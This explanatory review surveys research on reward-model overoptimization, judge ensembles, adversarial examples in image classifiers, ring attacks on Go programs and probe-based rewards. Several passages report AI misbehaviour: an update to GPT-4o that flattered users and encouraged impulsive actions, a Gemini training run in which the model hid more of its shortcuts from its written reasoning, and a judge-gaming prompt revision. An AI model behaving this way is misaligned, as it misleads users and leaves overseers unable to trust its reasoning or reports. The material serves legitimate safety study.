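Some newer methods skip the reward model and train a language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), still contains an implicit reward, because the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability acts as that answer's score.

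Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged whether each model's summaries were better than those in the dataset. The models' win rate rose and then fell as divergence grew. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern well, though a parabola in d fitted it about as well. Models with loose limits on divergence did best after a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest of their first pass.

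The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. The largest showed little or no decline under one method, IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of pushing them further and further apart. Overoptimization can therefore occur without a separate grader for another system to exploit, but it doesn't always appear within the range of optimization researchers test.

### Accurate judges that train worse models

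Developers may not be able to find the most robust reward model by choosing the one that scores best on a test of ordinary cases. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are about equally robust, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more data. But for two of their three methods, Rafailov and colleagues later found little or no relation between how accurately a model's implicit reward picked the preferred answer and how good its summaries were. For the third, the relation disappeared when they compared models of the same size.

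Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, looked for the same effect in creative writing. Their judges are language models that choose between two stories. Some were trained to reason before choosing, and the others to answer immediately. The 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of the votes on held-out stories.

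The judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often, at every size, than those that answered at once. But when Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train story-writing models, the models trained with the judges that answered at once scored higher on the gold model in seven of eight comparisons. Those models also declined less after their peak, losing an average of 60 points on a chess-style rating by the end of training, compared with 130 for the models trained with the reasoning judges.

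A test of one judge at several stages of its own training gave a similar result. The judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of story pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better writer. A judge's average accuracy on human-written stories doesn't show which mistakes it will make on the stories that training leads the writer to produce.

The gold model may have been biased toward the writers trained by the quick judges, since it also answers without reasoning and belongs to the same model family as the judges. When the researchers had a different judge compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose those writers 42 times, close to an even split. The finding that the more accurate judge can be the worse trainer is therefore well supported only if the gold model is the target.

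Writer size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. With judges that reasoned, the writers with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion writer at about step 320, and the 8-billion writer at about step 130. Larger writers may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. They may also just move away from their starting point faster, since the peaks were measured in training steps rather than divergence.

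### How much a given gain costs in data

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that developers allow.

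This result comes from a simple model in which each possible answer has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers are relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. Nobody has any information about the rest, so the most anyone can do is pick the best of the 2pM. The best of m normal draws is at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. Optimization sets a second limit, because a policy with a divergence of K can't raise average quality by more than σ√(2K). Together, the two limits give an upper bound of σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

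Aouad and colleagues also prove that, for large M and K, developers can achieve at least about 0.7 times this upper bound, even when the labels are noisy. To do this, developers take about √(2M) answers, compare every pair, and choose the relevant answer that wins most often.

More comparisons help only when data is the limiting factor, and in that case more optimization doesn't help and may do harm. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in proportion to log(pM). For best-of-n, K is roughly log n, so ten times as many comparisons support about ten times as many draws. However, their upper and lower bounds leave the right K uncertain by a factor of about two in nats, which for best-of-n can mean either a thousand draws or a million.

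If data is the limit, further gains require many more comparisons because the gain depends on log M. Multiplying the gain by √2, or about 1.4, requires doubling log M, which means squaring the number of comparisons. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a million for that increase and a trillion to double the original gain.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them up, and used the gold model to pick the better answer in each pair, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on amounts of data ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set. Then they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, used each proxy to select among them, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any number of draws.

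For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Gains from more data clearly slow down a great deal, but the exact form of the curve is less certain. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0%, and slightly more than √log M when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M. The results were similar when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning.

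The experiment covers almost exactly one squaring, since 600² is 360,000. The rule alone predicts that the peak gain will rise by a factor of about 1.4 over that range. But the fitted curves also include a constant, which can change the ratio, so a good fit doesn't confirm the factor of 1.4.

In the theory, comparisons provide no information about answers they don't include. Similarly, in Marklund and colleagues' theorem, knowing one outcome's value doesn't help predict another's. But every prompt and answer in the test was new, and the proxies still picked better answers than chance would, so they had learned something general about which answers the gold model scores highly. The theory represents this only through p, so the good fit is an empirical result and doesn't follow from the proof.

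Excellent answers are rare, so even with a perfect judge, squaring the number of draws would multiply the gain by only about 1.4. The slow growth also doesn't mean, then, that the proxies were poor. The amount of data needed is a reason to doubt that developers can reach very high quality by collecting labels, but it doesn't measure how wrong a reward model is. The rule covers only the best result reached during optimization, not the decline after the peak.

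### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Developers can train several reward models and average their scores, so that a bad answer wins only if most of them overrate it. This helps less when the models make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula in which J judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. When they tested judges from several model families, four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This implies an average correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

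A small gain of this kind can still allow much more search, because the upper bound on how far the selected answer's score exceeds its quality grows only with √log n, where n is the number of answers drawn. With 1.5 independent judges instead of one, developers could go from 1,000 draws to about 32,000 before the bound returned to its old level.

No method of combining the scores can detect a mistake that every judge makes. Suppose all the judges give long answers an extra point. Their scores are then the same as they would be if long answers really were a point better, and the judges agree in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that only outside evidence about quality, such as checking whether an answer is correct, can distinguish these cases. Agreement among judges is therefore not evidence that an answer is good, though disagreement is a useful warning about some errors.

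In one experiment, a very weak model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, and five judges scored them. Choosing the answer with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for a typical single judge and about 37% for a perfect judge. The ensemble reduced score inflation more clearly than it improved the choices. Taking the lowest of the five scores, penalizing disagreement and weighting the judges by their past errors all did about as well as the plain average.

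Afrin and Shihab note that earlier studies also found that ensembles reduced overoptimization, especially if their members already differed before being trained as reward models, but did not eliminate errors the members shared. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the use of ensembles to DPO by training several models and giving each answer the lowest score that any of them implies.

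The other common remedy is to lower the scores of unfamiliar answers, as Yu and colleagues do. They tested different weights for this penalty on grade-school maths, and familiarity alone accounted for most of the improvement. With 512 draws, using only the reward model scored 71.2%, while choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model scored 79.8%. The best mixture, with 80% of the weight on familiarity, scored 81.0%.

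On harder competition problems, the reward model made the result worse. Accuracy fell from a peak of 11.5% to 8.5% when answers were chosen by the reward model alone, from 12.3% to 10.1% with the combined score, and from 13.6% to 11.9% with familiarity alone. As in Carey's tests of quantilizers, most of the benefit came from staying close to ordinary behaviour.

### Failures outside the gold-model experiments

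In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, probably weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

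OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, though none of them measured flattery, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company trusted the test results and user feedback. Real people supplied the ratings and approved of answers that were bad for them, so the problem was not only that a reward model had misjudged what people would approve of.

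Google's case comes from a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the training signal depended partly on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training signal didn't depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

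The written reasoning had been a fairly good guide to what the model was doing, but it became less reliable once training put pressure on it. Gleave and McLean describe this danger, in which a detector that works as a monitor fails as a training signal.

Optimization can exploit a judge without changing a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in commercial use whose written instructions were revised to raise a judge's scores. One revision copied vocabulary that the judge favoured. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

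### Whether these reward models had the right concept

Wentworth could accept all of these results and still believe that a True Name stays correct under optimization. A judge that agrees with the gold model on only 82.3% of ordinary story pairs hasn't identified the gold model's concept of a good story, even on ordinary cases. Gao and colleagues' proxies were up to 2,000 times smaller than the model they imitated. It isn't surprising that such proxies fail under optimization, and their failure doesn't show that a proxy with perfect agreement on ordinary cases would fail too.

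The results suggest that raising a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test is not enough to make it safe to optimize. Raychev and colleagues' most accurate judges usually did not produce the best models when used for training. Wahi points out that it matters where a judge's errors lie. A judge that rates every answer one point too high still always picks the best answer, but a judge that misrates only one answer may not, if training can reach that answer.

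The trend with size offers some support for the view that a correctly identified concept stays correct. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and halving β can extend the useful range from hundreds of draws to millions. If β eventually reached zero, the concept would stay correct however far optimization went, at least for best-of-n. But a logarithmic trend over proxies of up to 3 billion parameters isn't enough to tell whether β would reach zero, and under the formula any positive β eventually leads to a decline. Nobody has tested the formula for best-of-n at the strength of search that worries Yudkowsky.

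These experiments don't settle Turner's argument either. He objects to agents that aim at a grader's score, but training can push a model towards high-scoring answers without giving it that aim. The experiments fit Shah's reply better, because flawed judgments produced flawed behaviour whether or not the model was trying to fool anyone.

A gold model also makes the problem easier than it would be with people, because it gives a definite score to any answer, however strange, and is a neural network like the proxies that imitate it. Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the gap between the labels and what people want. Raychev and colleagues' results suggest that this gap can be large. In one setting, when a writer's gold rating was at its highest, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The gold model rated these stories highly even though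 a reader who wanted variety would not.

A fairer test of a correctly identified concept would start with a network that already represents the target well and use that representation as the reward, instead of training a new model on a limited set of labels.

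## How learned concepts behave on inputs built to fool or maximize them

Image classifiers learn concepts such as "cat" and "truck" that match people's judgments on nearly all ordinary pictures. A computer can calculate how each pixel affects a classifier's score, which makes it unusually easy to search for pictures that raise or lower that score. Researchers have looked for small changes to a picture that change the label a classifier assigns, and for the pictures that score highest for a concept. Their results bear on whether exploitable errors diminish as models improve, and on whether a network's concept stays correct when someone maximizes its score.

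### How a small change flips a verdict

CIFAR-10 is a standard test made up of colour pictures in ten classes, such as horses and trucks. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. In the usual attack, the attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range, which people often don't notice. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still classifies correctly after the attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

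One explanation, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose the score for "cat" is a weighted sum of the picture's 3,072 numbers, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each number that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers the rest by the same amount. The score rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.017, 55 times less. The ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so for a larger picture with 150,528 numbers it is about 388. Real networks aren't linear, but they are close to linear over short distances, and an attacker can take several small steps, recalculating the best direction each time.

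The attacker in the example applies far more optimization than the reward-model experiments did. It picks one pattern of increases and decreases out of 2³⁰⁷², which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2,130 nats. Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n test reached about 10 nats.

Sören Mind (2017) used the same idea to explain why Garrabrant's counterexample to Goodhart's curse is harmless. In that counterexample, a search can adjust only a single visible quantity, whereas when a network estimates a quantity from thousands of numbers, a search can adjust all of them. Mind also pointed out that picking the best of many examples is a slow, evolutionary version of an attacker's gradient search.

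### Why networks have these weaknesses

The linear argument doesn't explain why a network gives weight to patterns that people ignore. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that many of these patterns help predict the right answer in ordinary pictures. They altered pictures so that a classifier mistook them for another class, then labelled them with that wrong class. A picture of a dog might carry a faint alteration and the label "cat". A new network trained on these pictures learned to classify ordinary, unaltered ones correctly, so the alterations labelled "cat" must have contained something that real pictures of cats also contain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists this key finding among the facts that any theory has to explain.

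If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the network's concept of "cat" partly tracks a real pattern that happens to accompany what people mean by the word, as snow accompanied the wolves in Armstrong's example. An attacker can make an image in which the two no longer occur together. Training on more pictures of the same kind wouldn't stop the network from using the pattern, because it helps the network classify those pictures correctly. This also counts against a strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the world seems to contain predictive patterns that networks use and people don't.

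Another explanation is that networks store more features than they can keep separate. A layer with n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than n features in that layer, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap usually causes little error because few features are active in any one picture. Suppose the direction for "cat" has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 200 unrelated features. If five of them are fully active in a picture, they add 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the reading for "cat". An attacker who activates all 200 at a tenth of full strength adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, as much as a real cat would.

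Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that represent 100 features with only 20 units. Networks that represented more features were generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs along with the right answers, made the toy networks represent fewer. The evidence from a real image classifier is weaker because Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition there only indirectly, and nobody has a way to change it directly. They suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They also suspect that the alterations in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment work because they combine many useful features that interfere with one another.

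Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more limited claim that superposition is enough to cause the weakness but isn't the only possible cause. For a simple linear network, they calculated the best attack from how its features overlap. Attacks found by an ordinary search pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score about 0. Their account also explains why an attack on one network often works on another. As the arrangement of features in separately trained networks became more similar, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%. Shared features may be one reason judges in an ensemble tend to make the same mistakes.

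Both explanations imply that the causes of the weakness are useful in ordinary use. Patterns that people ignore raise accuracy, and superposition lets a network represent more. Training only for accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore unlikely to remove either one.

### Robust accuracy and computing power

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The table's first row gives its figures for the most robust CIFAR-10 network, which dates from 2024 or earlier. ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, is a harder test, and each change is usually limited to 4/255. The ImageNet row combines Bunzel's figure for the best ordinary classifier with results for a leading robust network from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026).

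| Test | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered pictures | Robust network, unaltered pictures | Robust network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Adversarial training makes networks more robust but less accurate on unaltered pictures. When Bunzel compared networks with the same architecture, the training lowered this accuracy by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the test. This fits the idea that a network has to give up some of its capacity to be robust.

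More computing power improves robustness, but slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures and fitted curves to the results. They used the curves to design a larger run, with 300 million pictures and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, which raised the record for robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked pictures) from 71% to 74%. According to the curves, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, about the same as people achieve. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time.

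That forecast extrapolates the curves across almost nine orders of magnitude and assumes that methods stay the same, so better methods could make it obsolete. But it concerns a toy problem with ten classes, in which each number in the input can change by at most 3%. A planner that maximizes a concept has no such limit.

### Whether the same pictures fool people

The human figure of about 90% comes from a small study in which Bartoldson and colleagues showed people pictures that the attack had altered to fool their best network. About one picture in ten no longer fitted its original label. For example, a picture of a horse might no longer look like a horse to anyone. A network that labels such a picture differently isn't clearly wrong, so a perfect score on the test would be a sign that the network's labels differ from people's.

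Bartoldson and colleagues also review earlier experiments. Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that alterations designed to fool ordinary networks fooled people only when they had limited time to look. Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that alterations designed to fool adversarially trained networks fooled people more easily. In that study and in Bartoldson and colleagues' own, people sometimes couldn't identify the right class even with extra time.

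The encouraging interpretation is that a robust network relies on more of the same features as people do, so an attacker can't change its classification without changing something people can see. But the altered images started as a photograph of a horse, so people who now see another animal are wrong about what was photographed. Human judgment can therefore be a target too. Nobody knows how vulnerable it is, because an attacker can't calculate gradients through a person's brain as they can through a network. Reznik and colleagues mention the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each person may have individual weak points that experimenters have no practical way to find.

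### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, while KataGo was playing at superhuman strength. The opponent wins by luring KataGo into serious blunders. It otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs beat it easily, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help, and it also worked on other superhuman programs. These failures occurred even though Go seems a good place to look for a robust AI, because the best programs play far better than any person, opponents have only a limited set of legal moves, and the rules settle who has won.

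Most of the attacks involve a group of stones that forms a ring. KataGo misjudges how safe the ring is and loses it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker for 8% of the computing cost of the defence, and it won 92% of games.
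- Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo and an attacker for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat nearly all the earlier attackers. A new one, trained with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into that KataGo, won 81% of games against it.
- They built a strong Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, to see whether KataGo's architecture was to blame. Ring attacks beat that program too.

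The defences stopped known attacks and made new ones somewhat harder to find. Letting KataGo examine more positions before each move also helped, but the most recent version that Tseng and colleagues tested, from May 2024, still lost 56% of games to a ring attack when its search was about a thousand times larger than it needs for superhuman play.

A person can explain the ring attack to a beginner, who then knows how to defend against all its variants. KataGo trained on a great many rings and mostly learned to handle the variants it trained on. Its concept of a safe group is good enough for superhuman play but still differs from human players' concept. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing copies of itself that share its blind spots.

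Attackers needed unlimited query access to KataGo's network. A human opponent doesn't normally have this, but an agent searching for plans that score highest on its own concept always has that kind of access to the concept.

### Errors that nobody had to construct

Some errors occur without any attack. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) introduces 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It groups them into families of four close variants, each built around a question that at least one of five AI models had got wrong in four tries.

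Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Some fall is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time has an 89% chance of being right four times in a row if its errors are independent. But the best five could clearly do the tasks, since they succeeded on every family of variants when they needed only one success in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text.

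The gap between the two ways of scoring ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least. Errors on easy questions seem to become rarer as models improve, but even the best models failed about one family in seven, so there are still errors for a search to find.

### Pictures that maximize a concept

An attacker who wants to fool both people and a classifier has to start from a real picture and stay near it. A search for the highest score is not limited in this way, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed in 2015 that such searches can produce images that people can't recognize but that a classifier assigns to a particular class with near certainty.

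Salvatore and colleagues systematically adjusted random noise until a classifier was more than 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. With an ordinary network, the results still looked like noise. Real pictures in one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways, while the generated images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible ways. The region that the network classifies as "cat" therefore extends in almost every direction, and any picture lies close to it. Salvatore and colleagues think this is why small changes can make the network classify any picture as a cat.

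Salvatore and colleagues found the same with CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with written descriptions and so has a much wider range of concepts. CLIP gives a real picture a similarity of about 0.3 to a simple description such as "an image of a cat", and gives white noise about 0.25. When they maximized the similarity to "a photo of a bedroom", they found images that scored at least 0.6, and all the examples they show look like noise. Maximizing the similarity to a string of random letters worked just as well. An agent that tried to maximize CLIP's similarity score for a bedroom would therefore have no reason to produce a bedroom.

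Adversarial training partly changes this. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2019 that maximizing the scores of an adversarially trained classifier can produce recognizable objects. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that those with higher robust accuracy accept a smaller region of images. Every image from a network with 43% robust accuracy still looked like noise. At 71%, people could recognize a horse, a dog and a deer, but most of the other classes still gave noise. Even in the most robust networks, the accepted images varied in about 250 independent ways, more than ten times as many as real pictures do.

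These recognizable images are the best evidence that a network's own concept can stay correct when maximized. Robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident about real pictures, so an image that reaches 90% scores higher than nearly any real picture, and a few of these images still show the right animal. But Salvatore and colleagues stopped each search at 90%, so they didn't test whether the animal would stay recognizable if the search continued.

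Reznik and colleagues fairly object that experiments of this kind show little about how a network distinguishes one real object from another. A classifier's confident labeling of noise is clearly a mistake, but it was trained to tell cats from dogs and trucks, not from noise.

### Confining the search to realistic images

To test that line, Reznik and colleagues searched only among images from a generator, a network that had learned to produce realistic pictures. The search adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator's output rather than the pixels themselves. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and looked for images that two of them labeled differently, such as one that the first labeled a lion and the second a race car. Each search examined at most 11,000 images. Then 60 people chose between the two labels for 1,008 of the resulting images.

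People mostly agreed with one another. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time, while each classifier matched it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The classifiers did no better on images where all ten viewers gave the same answer.

The four classifiers had to average 50% because, when two of them disagreed, a person who had to pick one of their answers could match only one. The experiment could still have found one classifier that did much better than the others, but it didn't. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a classifier that shared people's concepts would have matched their answers about 86% of the time, even on images chosen to make it disagree with another classifier.

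This problem doesn't affect the results for classifiers that weren't used in the search. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 of them, all adversarially trained, and on average they matched an individual's choice 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for two people. The more robust classifiers were no closer to people than the less robust ones. Adversarial training only requires a network to give consistent answers in a small region around each training picture, so its boundaries can fall anywhere outside those regions.

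Confining the search to realistic images got rid of the meaningless ones, as advocates of conservative concepts would hope, but a fairly small search still found many errors. These errors were on images near the border between two classes, where a search for disagreement naturally ends up. Reznik and colleagues didn't search for the most lion-like image the generator can make, which might have turned up fewer errors.

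### A language model's features as a training reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a network's existing concept by training another network to maximize it. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that language models present as facts. Models often represent internally whether a claim is true, even when they state it wrongly. Prasad and colleagues trained probes, which are small networks, to read the internal activity of Gemma 3 12B and estimate whether a claim was false and whether an attempt to correct or retract it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, supplied the labels.

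They then trained a copy of Gemma to fix its own claims. When a probe flagged a claim, the copy could keep, retract or correct it. Its reward was the probes' estimate of success multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic. During training, the probes read the original Gemma's activity as it processed the copy's text, so the copy could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not how it represented the text.

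The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but only part of that reduction came from maximizing the feature. Of the 58 points, 10 came from the trained model's first drafts and 13 from the corrections themselves. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made it more careful in the rest of its answer. The system also generated 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to help pick one.

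The feature seems to have stayed accurate throughout. By Gemini's grading, the share of successful corrections rose for most of the 360 training steps, with no sign of the decline that Gao and colleagues saw in their reward models. Choosing among more versions of each correction also kept raising the success rate, up to the 256 versions that Prasad and colleagues tried. With 256 versions, choosing with the probes gave a success rate almost 15 points higher than choosing with Gemma's own grades. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it hadn't simply become evasive.

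This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find a good concept inside a network and use it directly. Prasad and colleagues suggest that it works because a small probe on top of existing features can't represent as many wrong rules as a full reward model can. But Gemini both supplied the labels and judged the results, so any mistakes it makes consistently would not show up, although the researchers also checked examples by hand. The optimization was also mild, since choosing among 256 versions is at most 4.5 nats, and optimizing against many ordinary reward models still improves results at that point. Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might change the outcome.

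The model also had to write legible text on the right topic, which limited the search to ordinary sentences. Salvatore and colleagues expect that language models, like image classifiers, respond strongly to many meaningless inputs. They think that for any given next word, exponentially many strings of gibberish probably make a model predict it with confidence. Searching all possible strings for the one that a probe rates most truthful would show whether this feature has the same weakness.
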